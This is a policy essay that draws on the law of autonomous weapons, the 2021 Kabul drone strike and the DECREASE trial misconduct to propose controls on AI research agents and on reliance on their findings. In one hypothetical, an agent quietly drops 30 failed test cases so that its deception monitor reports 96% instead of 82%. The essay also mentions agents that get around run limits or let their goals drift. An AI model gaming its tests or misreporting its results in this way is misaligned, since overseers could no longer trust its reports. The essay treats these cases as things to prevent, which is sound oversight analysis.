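According to Georgetown Law's *What We Do*, which introduces a project on cumulative civilian harm, international law governs individual attacks and the decision to use force, but still does not adequately require decision-makers to consider how harm adds up over time. So the objection to using the attack as a model is partly right, because even in its own field this unit does not account well for total harm.

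However, the example of the ten tests differs from a bombing campaign because no single test contributes an error. Deaths from bombing add up, and investigators can usually assign them to particular strikes. Human Rights Watch traced the deaths in Yugoslavia to 90 incidents, and twelve of those incidents accounted for nearly two-thirds of the deaths. Some cumulative harm, such as the trauma and decaying infrastructure that Just Security includes in the concept, is harder to divide up, but each strike still contributes some damage. Reviewers could examine each of the ten tests with unlimited care and find no errors to add up.

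### Targeting is a long process

It may also be unfair to describe a strike as a single decision. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018) describes a routine mission in which an F-16 is to bomb a military compound with GPS-guided weapons. The target is planned, but the situation can change, so the mission also goes through the cycle that armed forces use for targets that emerge during operations, from finding the target to assessing the result. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, argues that any analysis of human control should centre on these targeting practices. Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concludes that weapons which perform targeting tasks without direct human input may be lawful in many situations, provided that the state follows steps like NATO's and humans still make the critical decisions about when and how to use the weapon. On this view, a strike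 looks rather like a research programme, because both involve many people making many decisions over a long period.

This probably describes how armed forces work accurately, though how much of the control can sit in the early stages is disputed. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) criticise a Dutch approach, under which commanders exercise control when they plan the targeting, as too permissive. For research, the direction of the process matters more than its length, because findings spread outwards, whereas the steps of targeting converge on a particular target. The result about the monitor may end up in a product, a training set and three safety assessments, one of them begun after the original reviewer has left the company.

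The targeting process is therefore a poor model for producing findings, but quite a good one for preparing a decision to rely on them. In both targeting and deciding whether to rely on findings, many people contribute information towards one question that someone has to answer. The objection therefore supports choosing the decision to rely as the unit that a human must judge.

### Control without following every result

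Gusev and Bernal Neira reach a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. They estimate that it would take one person more than seven months to review what their agents produced in a few weeks, and they expect people to fall further behind. They don't think people have to lose control as a result. No chess player can follow a modern chess program, but people still decide what to use chess programs for.

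Under this proposal, people set the goals of the research and can stop it, while machine checks and agent reviewers do most of the checking. Experts then audit a random sample of the claims the agents have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models change. The proposal also requires enough people who understand the field to notice a shared error, and guardrails where a correct result could do harm. One place for a guardrail is the decision to use a result, where a regulator, a journal or an engineer can decline to rely on something nobody understands, even if that means moving more slowly than the agents could.

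Giving up human approval of every finding seems right, and Roff's point that weapons control never required a button press for every engagement supports it. An audit by sampling would also catch agent reviewers that let bad work through. But it measures only how many individual claims are wrong. In the example of the ten tests, an audit of all ten would find no errors, and the chance that the model is unsafe would still be 9%. For safety assessments, the proposal therefore depends heavily on the people who are supposed to notice a shared error, and Gusev and Bernal Neira admit that they can't yet say what those people will do. They also warn that a blind spot in a few widely used models could become a blind spot in a whole literature.

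Their evidence also comes from easier fields. The agents worked mainly on optimisation theory and physical science, where a computer can check many of the proofs and calculations. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part of the work they have checked. Chess is easier still, because every game ends with a result anyone can see. A safety assessment has no such safe feedback, because the first sign of a mistake may be a misaligned model already in use.

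A rule-maker can combine the two approaches by auditing samples of findings and reserving human judgement for decisions to rely on findings where a mistake would be serious or hard to reverse. The person who judges should see all the evidence for that decision together, grouped by the assumptions it rests on. The Protocol's rule against merging separate objectives is also worth copying. A laboratory shouldn't be able to approve the monitor once, "for monitoring", and then use it both to sort complaints and to justify releasing a model. In war the main danger is a unit that is too large. In research the unit can also be too small, so the rule should separate different uses without splitting up the evidence for any one of them.

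### Verdict on the unit

The requirement of case-by-case human judgement carries over to research, but the human must judge each consequential decision to rely on research, rather than each attack. Applying the requirement to each finding separately fails even when the reviewer has plenty of time. Suppose that the ten tests arrived one a month and a reviewer spent the whole month on each. The reviewer would approve ten sound tests, and the chance that the model is unsafe would still be 9%. A slower pace would help somewhat, because Bowkis and colleagues list the volume of research as one reason correlations are hard to spot, and a reviewer with more time might well notice the assumption that all ten tests share. But to act on it, the reviewer would have to judge the ten tests together, which the finding-by-finding rule doesn't require.

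## Limiting an operation in area, time and number of targets

A human who judges an attack in advance needs some assurance that the weapon will carry out that attack and not a different one. Conditions 2 and 5 on the states' list provide this assurance by limiting what the weapon may strike, for how long, over what area and how many times, and by confining it to a defined perimeter. A laboratory could copy these limits almost word for word, since stopping a research agent after 30 minutes is no harder than stopping a drone. But the limits would achieve much less in a laboratory, because states wrote them for devices that do most of their harm where and when they are used.

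### How limits make a weapon predictable

An autonomous weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a target profile, such as the shape or heat signature of a type of vehicle. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, identifies this trigger as the core of the problem, because the person who activates the weapon neither chooses nor knows exactly what it will strike, or when or where. The study recommends combining limits on the weapon's task with control of its surroundings (for instance, keeping civilians out) and human supervision. These measures narrow the possible outcomes enough for the commander to be reasonably certain about the weapon's effects, even without knowing which vehicle it will hit.

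How tightly an operation must be limited depends on where it takes place. Moyes argues in the Article 36 paper that predictability depends partly on the technology, but more fundamentally on how the technology interacts with its surroundings. A weapon that strikes anything with a large, hot engine is predictable in a desert that contains only tanks, but not beside a motorway. Moyes adds that in equally complex surroundings, a larger area and a longer time make a weapon less predictable and therefore reduce control. People and objects come and go in ways nobody anticipated, and the commander's intentions may change after the launch. The condition of equal complexity matters because a commander may understand a large stretch of sea better than a small piece of land.

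Suppose, for illustration, that civilian vehicles the weapon would mistake for targets appear at random on a stretch of farmland, on average once every 100 hours in each square kilometre. The expected number of such vehicles, *m*, is the area in square kilometres times the length of the operation in hours, divided by 100. The chance that at least one appears is 1 − e⁻ᵐ.

| Surroundings | Radius | Time | Chance of at least one mistakable vehicle or vessel |
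|---|---|---|---|
| Farmland | 2 km | 30 minutes | 6% |
| Farmland | 4 km | 30 minutes | 22% |
| Farmland | 2 km | 6 hours | 53% |
| Farmland | 4 km | 6 hours | 95% |
| Sea with a hundredth of the traffic | 4 km | 6 hours | 3% |

The weapon is the same in every case. A rule that only capped the radius at 4 km and the time at 6 hours would allow both the 95% case and the 3% case. This may be why the December text from the GGE on LAWS lists what to limit but contains no figures.

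Limits on the type of target instead make the information less likely to go out of date. In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC compares objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships, with a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. A weapon with a target profile for that bus may strike it after it has gone back to carrying civilians. A tank is much less likely to become a civilian object while the weapon is in the air.

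The number of engagements is the simplest thing to limit, because designers can build the limit into the weapon. CNAS (2021), an American defence think tank, describes the US Army Tactical Missile System as meant to carry six submunitions up to 190 miles. A human would pick a concentrated group of targets, and each submunition would then find and attack an armoured vehicle by itself. Even if something went wrong, one missile could make no more than six attacks.

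### What armed forces do now

Armed forces already use most of these limits together. According to the ICRC's October 2025 paper, they generally use autonomous weapons only against military objects such as incoming missiles, radars and warships. Most of these weapons operate only where there are no civilians, or behind barriers that keep civilians out. Many are fixed in place. A human operator supervises almost all of them live and can step in, though landmines are the main exception.

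This practice shows that armed forces can work within tight limits. It is weaker evidence of how much each limit contributes, because a fixed gun that shoots down missiles over an empty sea under live supervision is subject to all of them at once. The ICRC also says that the current limits don't resolve every concern, and that a weapon used within them may still strike something its user didn't intend. Enemies make this more likely by hacking the weapon, feeding it false signals or disguising targets. The limits may also be loosening, as armed forces invest in swarms, attack drones that wait over an area for a target, and weapons for a wider range of targets and situations.

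### Half an hour of fighting and half an hour of research

All these limits rest on the assumption that limiting an operation also limits its effects. Suppose a weapon can operate within a radius of 2 km, for 30 minutes, and strike three times. Its warhead can injure people up to 50 metres away, and the commander has good reason to believe that no more than 20 people will be within 50 metres of any point in the area during that half-hour. In the worst case, the weapon injures or kills 3 × 20 = 60 people, all within 2.05 km of the centre. The commander can work this out before the launch, compare it with what the attack would gain, and decide against it.

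The calculation leaves out indirect harm, such as the harm a strike on a power line could do to patients in a hospital 30 km away a week later. The figure of 20 people may also be wrong. The assumption is therefore an approximation even in war, but it's a fairly good one for explosives, because each warhead explodes only once and does most of its damage immediately and nearby.

Now suppose that a laboratory gives a research agent 30 minutes, a fixed amount of computing power and no network access. The agent produces one finding, the mistaken claim about the deception monitor. Two other works rely on it, and two further works rely on each of those. If this continues for five rounds, the number of dependent works is

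2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62.

After *n* rounds there are 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 dependent works, so five more rounds would raise the total from 62 to 2,046. For the same finding, the total doesn't depend on how long the agent ran, how much computing power it used or what network access it had.

The example assumes steady doubling for simplicity. Many findings have no dependants, and the same later work may rely on several earlier ones, which would make the total smaller. Not all 62 works would be wrong, since some might mention the finding only in passing and others might test it. Still, nobody can work out a worst case from the limits on the run, because 62 is only the total at the point where the example ends, not a maximum like the commander's 60.

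Moyes's argument about surroundings explains the difference. The agent works in a closed computer environment that the laboratory built and understands, but the finding's surroundings are all the places where people rely on it. Anyone can copy the finding any number of times, and it may be in use for decades, so it has the large area and long duration that Moyes associates with weak control. A tighter perimeter wouldn't help, because the research is only worth doing if the finding gets out, whereas an army wants its weapon to stay inside.

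The December text also prohibits using a weapon if its effects in an attack can't be anticipated and limited as the law requires. Rule-makers should not copy this into rules for AI research. People who publish a finding can rarely say who will use it or for what, so the rule would prohibit most research, including most research that makes AI safer.

### Limits that still help

Research agents can do harm before they produce any finding. An agent might delete files, spend money, send messages to strangers or break into another organisation's computers. A laboratory can set limits to reduce this damage, much as an army does, by restricting the agent's time, computing power, spending, network access and accounts. A laboratory also has some advantages over an army. It can build the agent's surroundings itself, use copies instead of real systems, and leave out anything the agent shouldn't touch.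 It doesn't usually face an enemy who is trying to mislead the agent, though it should still plan for agents that try to get around the limits.

The limits have to cover everything that works together with the agent. Weapons negotiators have a similar difficulty. The September report describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", and Aurel Sari explains in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) why it may be impossible to say in advance what belongs to that combination. In a network, one sensor may spot the target, another component confirm it and a third strike, and these roles can change with the circumstances. Similarly, a research agent limited to 30 minutes could pass its work to a second agent with no time limit. The laboratory would therefore do better to set one budget for the whole task,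 including any helpers.

Limits on the subject of research correspond to limits on types of target. Some findings, such as a way to make a virus spread more easily, are dangerous by nature, like the tank in the ICRC's comparison of the tank and the bus. Banning research on that subject works because it prevents the dangerous finding from being made. Most findings are more like the bus, because whether they do harm depends on how people use them. A ban on research into monitoring would prevent correct findings about monitoring as well as mistaken ones.

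A cap on the number of analyses is unusual because it both limits the run and helps a reviewer judge the finding. Suppose an agent looks for an effect that doesn't exist, and each analysis has a 5% chance of finding it by luck. With three independent analyses, the chance of at least one false success is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. With 40, it is 87%. A reviewer who knows that the agent could run only three analyses therefore has a better reason to believe the one it reports. But the cap has no effect on how far the finding spreads afterwards.

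### Limiting what a finding may be used for

The nearest substitute is to put the limits on the use of the finding. Each weapons limit has a rough counterpart.

| Limit on a weapon | The same limit on a research run | Nearest limit on the use of a finding |
|---|---|---|
| Types of target | Questions the agent may work on | Decisions that may rest on the finding |
| Duration | Running time | Date by which someone must test it again |
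| Geographical scope or perimeter | Networks, files and accounts the agent can reach | AI models and settings it applies to |
| Number of engagements | Number of experiments | Number of works that may rely on it before a new test |

For the monitoring method, a laboratory could allow its staff to use the finding to choose transcripts for human review, but not as evidence that a model is safe to release. It could limit the finding's use to the two models that the agent tested, end that permission after six months, and require someone to repeat the experiment once ten works rely on the finding.

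Unlike a time limit on the run, such rules affect the numbers in the example of dependent works. If they reduced the average number of works that rely on each earlier one from two to one, five rounds would produce 5 dependent works instead of 62. If the average, *b*, were below one, the expected total would never exceed *b* ÷ (1 − *b*), however many rounds there were. For an average of 0.8, that limit is 4 dependent works. This is as close as research comes to the commander's worst case, but it limits only the expected total, and a particular finding could still spread much further.

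Limiting how a research finding is used is harder than limiting a missile's targets by building it with six submunitions. Of the 62 works that use the finding, only two take it directly from its source, and the other 60 get it through another work. If the limits are attached only to the original, most people who rely on the finding will never see them. Each work therefore has to inherit the limits of the works it relies on.

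Inside one laboratory, software could do much of this. Agents would get findings from a shared store. The store would not supply a finding for a use outside that finding's limits, and it would mark an agent's new work with the limits of everything the agent had read. It would have to record what each agent read, because an agent can restate a finding in its own words and leave out the limits. Inherited limits would also accumulate. Work that relies on twenty findings, each with its own expiry date, might need attention every few weeks, and people would soon start to ignore the warnings. Somebody would need the authority to lift a limit after a new test.

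Control is much weaker outside the laboratory. A contract binds only those who sign it, and copyright doesn't protect facts. The laboratory could keep the finding secret, but then it would lose outside critics who might notice if the finding is wrong.

Limits on use are probably most practical to enforce when someone makes a consequential decision to rely on a finding. That decision is also the best unit for human judgement. A regulator or release committee can require anyone who submits a safety assessment to list the findings the assessment rests on, with their limits, and can refuse evidence that is out of date or comes from a different kind of model. It doesn't have to follow all 62 works to do this. This approach would leave the many smaller uses uncontrolled, and it works only if the regulator or committee can actually refuse evidence.

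### Systems that change their own task

Condition 3, which prevents a weapon from significantly modifying its own mission parameters, fits research much better. In war, it is meant to protect the human's judgement and all the other limits. A commander who approved a radius of 2 km has not approved 10 km, and the limit doesn't constrain the weapon if the weapon can widen it. The condition assumes that a human sets certain things in advance and that somebody can tell them apart from the choices left to the machine. This is usually true of research, where a person can set the question, the measure of success, the data and the budget before a run starts.

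Suppose a laboratory asks an agent to build a monitor that catches at least 95% of deceptions, and provides 200 staged deceptions as a test. The agent's monitor catches 164 of them, or 82%. The agent then decides that 30 of the missed cases are too ambiguous to count and removes them. The monitor's score is now 164 out of 170, or 96%, and the agent reports success. Every number in the report may be correct, but the person in charge approved a test with all 200 cases.

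To prevent this, the laboratory can let the agent read the test cases and the scoring program but not change them, or hide them from the agent entirely. The agent may propose a new measure, but a person decides whether to accept it. If the person does, the report should give the result under both measures, so that readers see the 82% as well as the 96%. Medical researchers register the main outcome of a trial in advance for much the same reason, since people are also tempted to change their measure after seeing the results.

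Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records concern among participants in the weapons talks about the word "significantly". The word leaves room for a weapon to make changes that someone considers small. In the United Nations' transcript of the 3 September session, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies in the Area of Lethal* (2026), the chair said that the draft now used "material" throughout because terms such as "substantially" were ambiguous. "Material" is hardly more exact. A laboratory can avoid the problem by requiring human approval for every change to the measure of success, however small, because a research agent can nearly always wait for an answer, while a weapon in flight may not have time to ask.

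The rule shouldn't cover everything the agent decides, or there would be little point in using an agent. At the United Nations session, Türkiye gave self-protection and navigation as examples of what a weapon may still do by itself. For a research agent, the equivalents are writing code, choosing the order of experiments and dropping an approach that isn't working. Exploratory research is harder to fit under the rule, because its most valuable result may be that the original question was the wrong one. The agent should be free to report that and suggest a better question, but not to replace the question and present the answer as what the person had asked for.

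A laboratory also has to watch for gradual changes. A weapon that learns during its mission could alter its parameters little by little, with no single decision to change them. A research agent that keeps notes for its later runs could similarly change its goal if each run reworded it slightly. Restoring the original wording at the start of every run would prevent most of these changes.

### Verdict on the limits

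Limits on area, duration and number carry over as a way to contain what a research agent does while it works, but they are structurally unable to control the effects of its findings. If a human researcher spent six months on the same experiment and made the same mistake, five rounds of reliance would still produce 62 dependent works. The rounds might then take years instead of days, which would give people longer to notice the mistake, but a limit on the researcher's working hours would not help them notice it. To control the effects of findings, a rule-maker should limit their use instead, at least where someone has the power to refuse. The ban on a system changing its own mission parameters carries over, and a laboratory can make it stricter than the weapons version by leaving out "significantly".

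## Tracing harm back to a strike or to a finding

Limits on a weapon reduce harm but do not prevent all of it, and someone should have to answer for a strike that kills the wrong people. Condition 6 on the states' list, which covers responsibility and the investigation of incidents, is meant to ensure this. The responsible chain of command in condition 1 helps investigators work out who decided what, because it sets a known order among the people who plan, approve and carry out an attack.

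The December text from the GGE on LAWS also asks states to give operators understandable controls, instructions and training, which has the side effect of making it harder for an operator to claim ignorance afterwards. The campaign Stop Killer Robots goes further in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), arguing that meaningful accountability is possible only with meaningful human control.

These measures assume that investigators can see the harm and connect it to a particular act and to particular people. Two documented cases test this assumption, one from war and one from medical research. In both cases, people made the decisions at their own pace, so machine speed can't explain any difficulty in tracing the harm.

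### The Kabul strike

On 26 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Afghanistan, an attack by the local branch of Islamic State killed 13 US service members and more than 100 civilians at Kabul airport. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded US forces in the region, said in a briefing that the Americans received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about further attacks, some of it conflicting, in the 36 hours before their own strike (U.S. Central Command, 2021). A recurring detail was that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla.

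At 8:52 a.m. on 29 August, a white Corolla arrived at a compound that the Americans associated with the group. They followed the car for eight hours with remotely piloted drones while the men in it loaded and unloaded bags and jugs around the city. At 4:51 p.m., it backed into a courtyard about 3 km from the airport. Two minutes later, one Hellfire missile hit it.

The missile killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The Center for Civilians in Conflict (CIVIC, 2021) names Zemari Ahmadi, three of his children (Zamir, 20, Faisal, 16, and Farzad, 10) and a cousin, Naser, 30. The other five children were Arwin, 7, Benyamin, 6, Malika, 3, Hayat, 2, and Somaya.

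About six hours after the strike, Central Command acknowledged that it might have killed civilians, and McKenzie ordered an investigation within a day. But the day after the strike, a general told reporters that it had hit its target (Rev, *Pentagon John Kirby & Hank Taylor Press Briefing Transcript August 30*, 2021). Officials kept defending the strike until journalists cast doubt on it (Roll Call, *Pentagon admits Kabul drone strike killed only civilians*, 2021). News organisations had found that the driver was an aid worker (FOX 13 News, *Pentagon says Afghanistan drone strike that killed 10 civilians in August*). The family had said from the outset that the United States had killed the wrong people, according to the American Civil Liberties Union (2021). McKenzie admitted the mistake on 17 September, 19 days after the strike.

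During those 19 days the dispute was about who the dead were, and people who had known them could answer that. Nobody disputed which missile had destroyed the car or who had fired it.

McKenzie accepted full responsibility as the commander. On 3 November the Air Force's inspector general, Sami Said, reported finding no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual. He blamed an "aggregate process breakdown" involving many people, according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). Video from two minutes before the launch showed a child in the compound whom nobody noticed at the time, according to CBS News' *Pentagon probe found no negligence in botched Kabul airstrike*. Said left any discipline to the chain of command.

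McKenzie and another senior general then reviewed Said's report and recommended improvements but no punishments (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *No Accountability for Kabul Airstrike That Killed 10 Civilians, Pentagon Says*). McKenzie was therefore advising on punishment after accepting full responsibility himself. On 13 December officials confirmed that no troops would face discipline (Baldor, 2021, *No troops disciplined in US strike killing Afghan civilians*). Outsiders can't easily judge whether the outcome was fair, because the Pentagon kept the report classified and released a one-page fact sheet (Just Security, 2021, *The Missing Kabul Drone Strike Report*).

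The Kabul strike fit the assumption behind the accountability conditions well, since the harm was visible, the act was known and a named commander accepted responsibility. But nobody was punished, because punishment also requires fault, and Said didn't find enough of it in any one person. Amoroso and Tamburrini worry that autonomous weapons will leave nobody to punish for unlawful killing. Kabul came close to that result even though people made every decision. Human control evidently doesn't guarantee accountability, though Stop Killer Robots may be right that accountability requires it.

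### The DECREASE trials

Beta-blockers are drugs that dampen the heart's response to stress hormones. In the 1990s, doctors hoped that a short course around the time of an operation would prevent heart attacks. Don Poldermans, a cardiologist at Erasmus University in Rotterdam, led six studies called DECREASE. Two of them, DECREASE I and DECREASE IV, were randomised trials of this use. DECREASE I had only 112 patients. Within a month of surgery, 3.4% of those on beta-blockers had died of cardiac causes or had a non-fatal heart attack, compared with 34% of the others, according to Science's *Suspect drug research blamed for massive death toll* (2014).

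Most of the later account comes from *Perioperative β blockade* by Cole and Francis (2014), two cardiologists at Imperial College London. The American entry for 2001 comes from *A nationwide observational cohort study of the relationship between beta-blockade and survival*, and the last entry comes from The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Poldermans's team publishes DECREASE I. |
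| 2001 | A US government report rates beta-blockers around surgery as the second-best practice for preventing surgical deaths. |
| 2008 | POISE, a trial with 8,351 patients, finds fewer heart attacks but more strokes and more deaths. |
| 2009 | DECREASE IV reports a benefit. The European Society of Cardiology gives the drugs its strongest recommendation, class I, for certain high-risk patients. |
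| November 2011 | Erasmus reports fictitious data in the DECREASE studies and dismisses Poldermans. The Society declares itself confident in its guideline. |
| October 2012 | Erasmus publishes its final report, which questions the reliability of DECREASE IV. |
| July 2013 | A re-analysis without the DECREASE trials finds 27% more deaths among patients who start beta-blockers. |
| 1 August 2014 | The Society lowers its recommendation to class IIb, for treatments whose usefulness is less well established. |
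| 2022 | The Society advises against starting the drugs routinely. |

The misconduct was discovered twelve years after DECREASE I, and the recommendation took nearly three more years to change. Poldermans had chaired the group that wrote the 2009 guideline, and its first three authors had worked on all six DECREASE studies. Erasmus investigated DECREASE IV and found no record of anyone prescribing the drug to a patient. It also found that the committee that supposedly judged the outcomes did not exist. Poldermans admitted misconduct but denied fraud, and blamed gaps in the records on water damage and on the university throwing files away, according to Retraction Watch's *Final report on cardiology researcher Poldermans confirms claims of misconduct* (2012).

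Darrel Francis led the re-analysis, which appeared online in the journal *Heart*. It included eleven trials, nine of which reported deaths, according to the German drug bulletin Der Arzneimittelbrief. NEJM's *European Heart Guidelines Based on Disgraced Research* (2013) reports that 162 of 5,264 patients (3.08%) died on beta-blockers and 129 of 5,265 (2.45%) died on placebo. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives a risk ratio of 1.26. The published figure is 1.27, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.01 to 1.60. A small difference like this is normal, because researchers who combine trials first compare patients within each trial.

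### The dispute over the number of deaths

In 2013 Francis's group estimated that the European guideline might be causing up to 10,000 deaths a year in the UK, where surgeons performed 2.5 million relevant procedures annually. In January 2014 Cole and Francis extended the calculation to Europe in an article for the *European Heart Journal*. *Science* reported the result as 800,000 deaths. The *European Heart Journal*, which belongs to the Society that issued the guideline, removed the article within 48 hours because nobody had peer-reviewed it. When reviewers then assessed the article, they advised taking the figures out.

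The calculation multiplied the number of operations by the death rate and the drug's effect, using a formula that the DECREASE leaders had published in 2004. The weak point is the estimate of the drug's effect, because POISE supplied 8,351 of the 10,529 patients in the re-analysis and 226 of the 291 deaths. The result therefore depends heavily on whether POISE resembled ordinary practice. Eric Boersma, who co-wrote both DECREASE trials and the guideline, told *Science* that POISE used high doses and started them dangerously late, a few hours before surgery. The European Society of Cardiology's *Beta Blockers and Perioperative Care* (2014) makes the same objection.

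Cole and Francis reply that the dose was conventional. It slowed patients' hearts by 7 beats a minute, compared with 11 to 13 in DECREASE I. This is a good answer on the dose, but it doesn't show whether the drugs would be safe if doctors started them weeks earlier. According to Francis, nobody outside the DECREASE group had tested that. Researchers later pooled 16 trials and found a risk ratio of 1.17, with an interval from 0.89 to 1.54, so the drugs may have caused no extra deaths.

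The guideline itself, *Guidelines for pre-operative cardiac risk assessment and perioperative cardiac management* (Poldermans, Bax and colleagues, 2009), allows a rough check on the European total. It puts the number of major operations on patients with cardiac risk at about 7 million a year, or 35 million over five years. If 2.45% of those patients would have died anyway, that is about 860,000 deaths. A 27% increase adds roughly 230,000 deaths. Using the ends of the re-analysis's confidence interval instead gives about 9,000 and 510,000 additional deaths.

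Even these numbers are based on the assumption that every patient started beta-blockers because of the guideline, which is certainly false. Reaching 800,000 deaths would take more operations or a higher death rate. The estimate looks too high, but the true number could be anything from zero to many thousands. Francis told *NEJM* that there was no reliable way to find out.

### Large harm that nobody can prove in a single case

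Suppose the risk ratio of 1.27 is exactly right. For every 100 patients who would have died without the drug, 127 die with it. The drug is responsible for 27 of those 127 deaths, so the share of deaths due to treatment is

(1.27 − 1) ÷ 1.27 = 0.21, or 21%.

A family whose relative died after taking beta-blockers could therefore say there was a 21% chance that the drug caused the death. Among 1,000 such deaths, the drug caused about 213. But if each family had to show that the drug was more likely than not the cause, all 1,000 would fail, including the 213 who were right.

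The result does not depend much on which estimate one prefers.

| Outcome and estimate | Risk ratio | Share due to the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Death, low end of the re-analysis | 1.01 | 1% |
| Death, later pooling of 16 trials | 1.17 | 15% |
| Death, re-analysis | 1.27 | 21% |
| Death, high end of the re-analysis | 1.60 | 38% |
| Stroke, re-analysis | 1.73 | 42% |

The share passes one half only when the risk ratio is above 2. Details of the case can help a little. The claim is stronger for a patient who had a stroke than for one who died of something unrelated, but even the stroke is more likely than not to have had another cause.

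The calculation assumes that the drug never saved anyone who would otherwise have died. This is probably wrong, since the drug prevented some heart attacks. The two groups in the re-analysis were almost the same size, with 162 deaths on the drug and 129 without it, a difference of 33. If the drug also saved 20 patients, it must have caused 53 deaths, which is 33% of the 162. So the 21% is a minimum, given the risk ratio. The drug would have to save 49 patients before it was responsible for more than half of the 162 deaths, and it would be surprising if a drug saved so many and killed even more.

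Without the missile, the ten people killed in the Kabul courtyard would almost certainly have lived through the afternoon. The strike's share of their deaths is therefore close to 100%, so this calculation would be pointless there.

One remedy would be to pay every family about 21% of full compensation. For 1,000 deaths, the total would correctly equal 213 full payments, but every family would get the wrong amount. This also wouldn't make anyone answer for a particular death, and Amoroso and Tamburrini already reject compensation as a substitute for punishment.

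### Delay, spread and the number of people involved

The problems with DECREASE had several causes, which need different remedies. Delay made it hard to establish what had happened. Erasmus left DECREASE I out of its first inquiries because the trial was more than ten years old. When the university later examined it, investigators couldn't identify the patients, and members of two committees named in the original paper denied having served on them. In 2014 the *European Heart Journal* published a formal warning about a DECREASE paper from 2001. Retraction Watch's *“Wide differences in the memories” prompt expression of concern for Poldermans paper* (2014) takes its title from that warning.

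A laboratory can do much better than this. Research agents work on computers, which can keep every version of the code, the data and the instructions, so tracing harm depends less on people's memories. Storage costs money, and someone has to stop the agents from altering the records, but both problems can be solved. Harm from a finding will still arrive late, so the laboratory should keep its records for as long as anyone might rely on the finding, which may be decades.

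Even with better records, the harm would have been hard to trace because it was spread across so many patients. *Beta-blocker efficacy across different cardiovascular indications* puts the harm at one extra death for every 214 patients treated. At the death rate in the re-analysis, about five of those 214 would have died without the drug. A doctor who gave it to all of them might see six deaths instead of five, perhaps over several years. Chance alone often makes a bigger difference than that, so even a careful doctor couldn't detect the harm by watching these patients.

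Large collections of patient records don't necessarily reveal it either. Cole and Francis discuss an American study in which 1.4% of 55,138 patients on beta-blockers died, compared with 1.0% of 81,607 others. When its researchers matched similar patients, beta-blockers were associated with fewer deaths. The later study of hip-fracture patients also found fewer deaths among those on beta-blockers. Only randomised trials can really separate the effect of the drug from the condition of the patients who take it. A laboratory could run a comparable trial for a minor use of a finding, for instance by sorting half of its customer complaints with the deception monitor and half without, but it could hardly do so for the release of a model that might be dangerous.

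When harm spreads, investigators can also look for it in the wrong place. When Erasmus dismissed Poldermans, the hospital announced that the misconduct had "no medical implications for the patients who took part in the studies", according to MDedge's *Shattered trust mars Don Poldermans research*. Even if that was true, the larger danger was to patients who had never taken part but were having operations in other hospitals under a guideline that relied on the studies.

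Many people also stood between the finding and the harm. Poldermans's team produced the data, and referees and editors accepted the papers. The 2009 guideline lists more than 60 authors, contributors, committee members and reviewers. In the United States, several bodies made the practice a measure of hospital quality, as *Quantity Over Quality* describes, which gave hospitals another reason to follow it. The guideline leaves the final judgement to the doctor who prescribes the drug, but that doctor had no way to inspect the data and good reason to trust the experts. The experts, in turn, could say that they had only given advice.

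Cole and Francis also report, citing an anonymous source, that members of the guideline group had signed a confidentiality agreement. If so, outsiders would find it even harder to learn who had argued for what. An army's chain of command is supposed to prevent this sort of confusion. A laboratory has one too, but it covers only the laboratory's own staff. Similarly, the Society could not order doctors to start or stop prescribing beta-blockers.

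Records of who relied on what would clear up part of the confusion, but sometimes no single finding changes the outcome. Take the deception monitor again, as one of sixty lines of evidence in a safety assessment. Suppose the committee will release the model if at least 50 lines are favourable, and 57 are. Without the mistaken finding about the monitor, 56 would be left and the committee would still release the model. The same is true of each of the other 56 favourable findings, so the people behind any one of them can truthfully say that it made no difference. The committee's decision to rely on the findings did make a difference, and somebody can still be held to account for it, which is another reason to attach human judgement to that decision.

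### Civilian deaths that go unseen

War doesn't always leave clearer evidence than research does. Kabul was an unusually easy case because journalists were paying attention and the relatives could talk to them. The ACLU argues that this public attention set the strike apart from many others in Afghanistan.

The strike cell, the team that ran the operation, reported only two adult men at the scene. After reports of civilian casualties, it reviewed its footage and noticed a few partly hidden figures moving in the compound. If nobody on the ground had reported the deaths, the official count of civilian deaths might still be zero. Armed forces that count from the air and wait for complaints will tend to miss people, especially in places that reporters can't reach. They may also be slow to accept what they are told, as the 19 days it took in Kabul suggest.

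A strike near Baghuz in Syria in 2019 killed dozens of people, including women and children. A later US investigation, ordered by the defence secretary, found no violation of the law of war but did find procedural mistakes in the aftermath, according to Baldor in *Watch live*. Nobody was disciplined in that case either, and the defence secretary was disappointed with how the military had handled it.

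Armed forces therefore often fail to meet the accountability conditions that states are writing for autonomous weapons. But someone with access to the site of a strike can usually find out who died and from what, even if the military didn't. This sometimes fails because access is refused or bodies disappear. For the patients who took beta-blockers, even the most thorough investigation could only estimate the probability that the drugs harmed any one of them.

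Research has an advantage at one point in the chain, because findings usually carry their authors' names. Erasmus needed only a few months to hold Poldermans responsible for the data, and it dismissed him for misconduct without anyone having to prove a death. In Kabul, investigators could name all ten victims but found nobody to discipline. Still, the advantage may be smaller than DECREASE suggests, because that case involved misconduct. If the same false result had come from an honest mistake, Erasmus would have had little reason to dismiss anybody. Research agents may often make mistakes of that kind, which no human intended or knew about.

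### Verdict on accountability

The requirement for a responsible chain of command carries over to research inside an organisation, where managers can give orders and investigators can check who approved what. The requirement that people answer for the harm itself fails for structural reasons wherever a finding slightly raises a risk that many people already face. The DECREASE case is a real example. The research ran at human pace throughout, and slowing it down would not have made any victim easier to identify.

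The condition can carry over if it is changed to hold people responsible for their conduct. Someone should be responsible for how a finding was checked, and someone for each consequential decision to rely on it, even if no victim is ever identified. Investigations should begin when a finding proves false, without waiting for harm, and should identify who relied on it. Francis's group made a similar request in medicine, asking that named individuals commit to retracting a guideline if it proves harmful.

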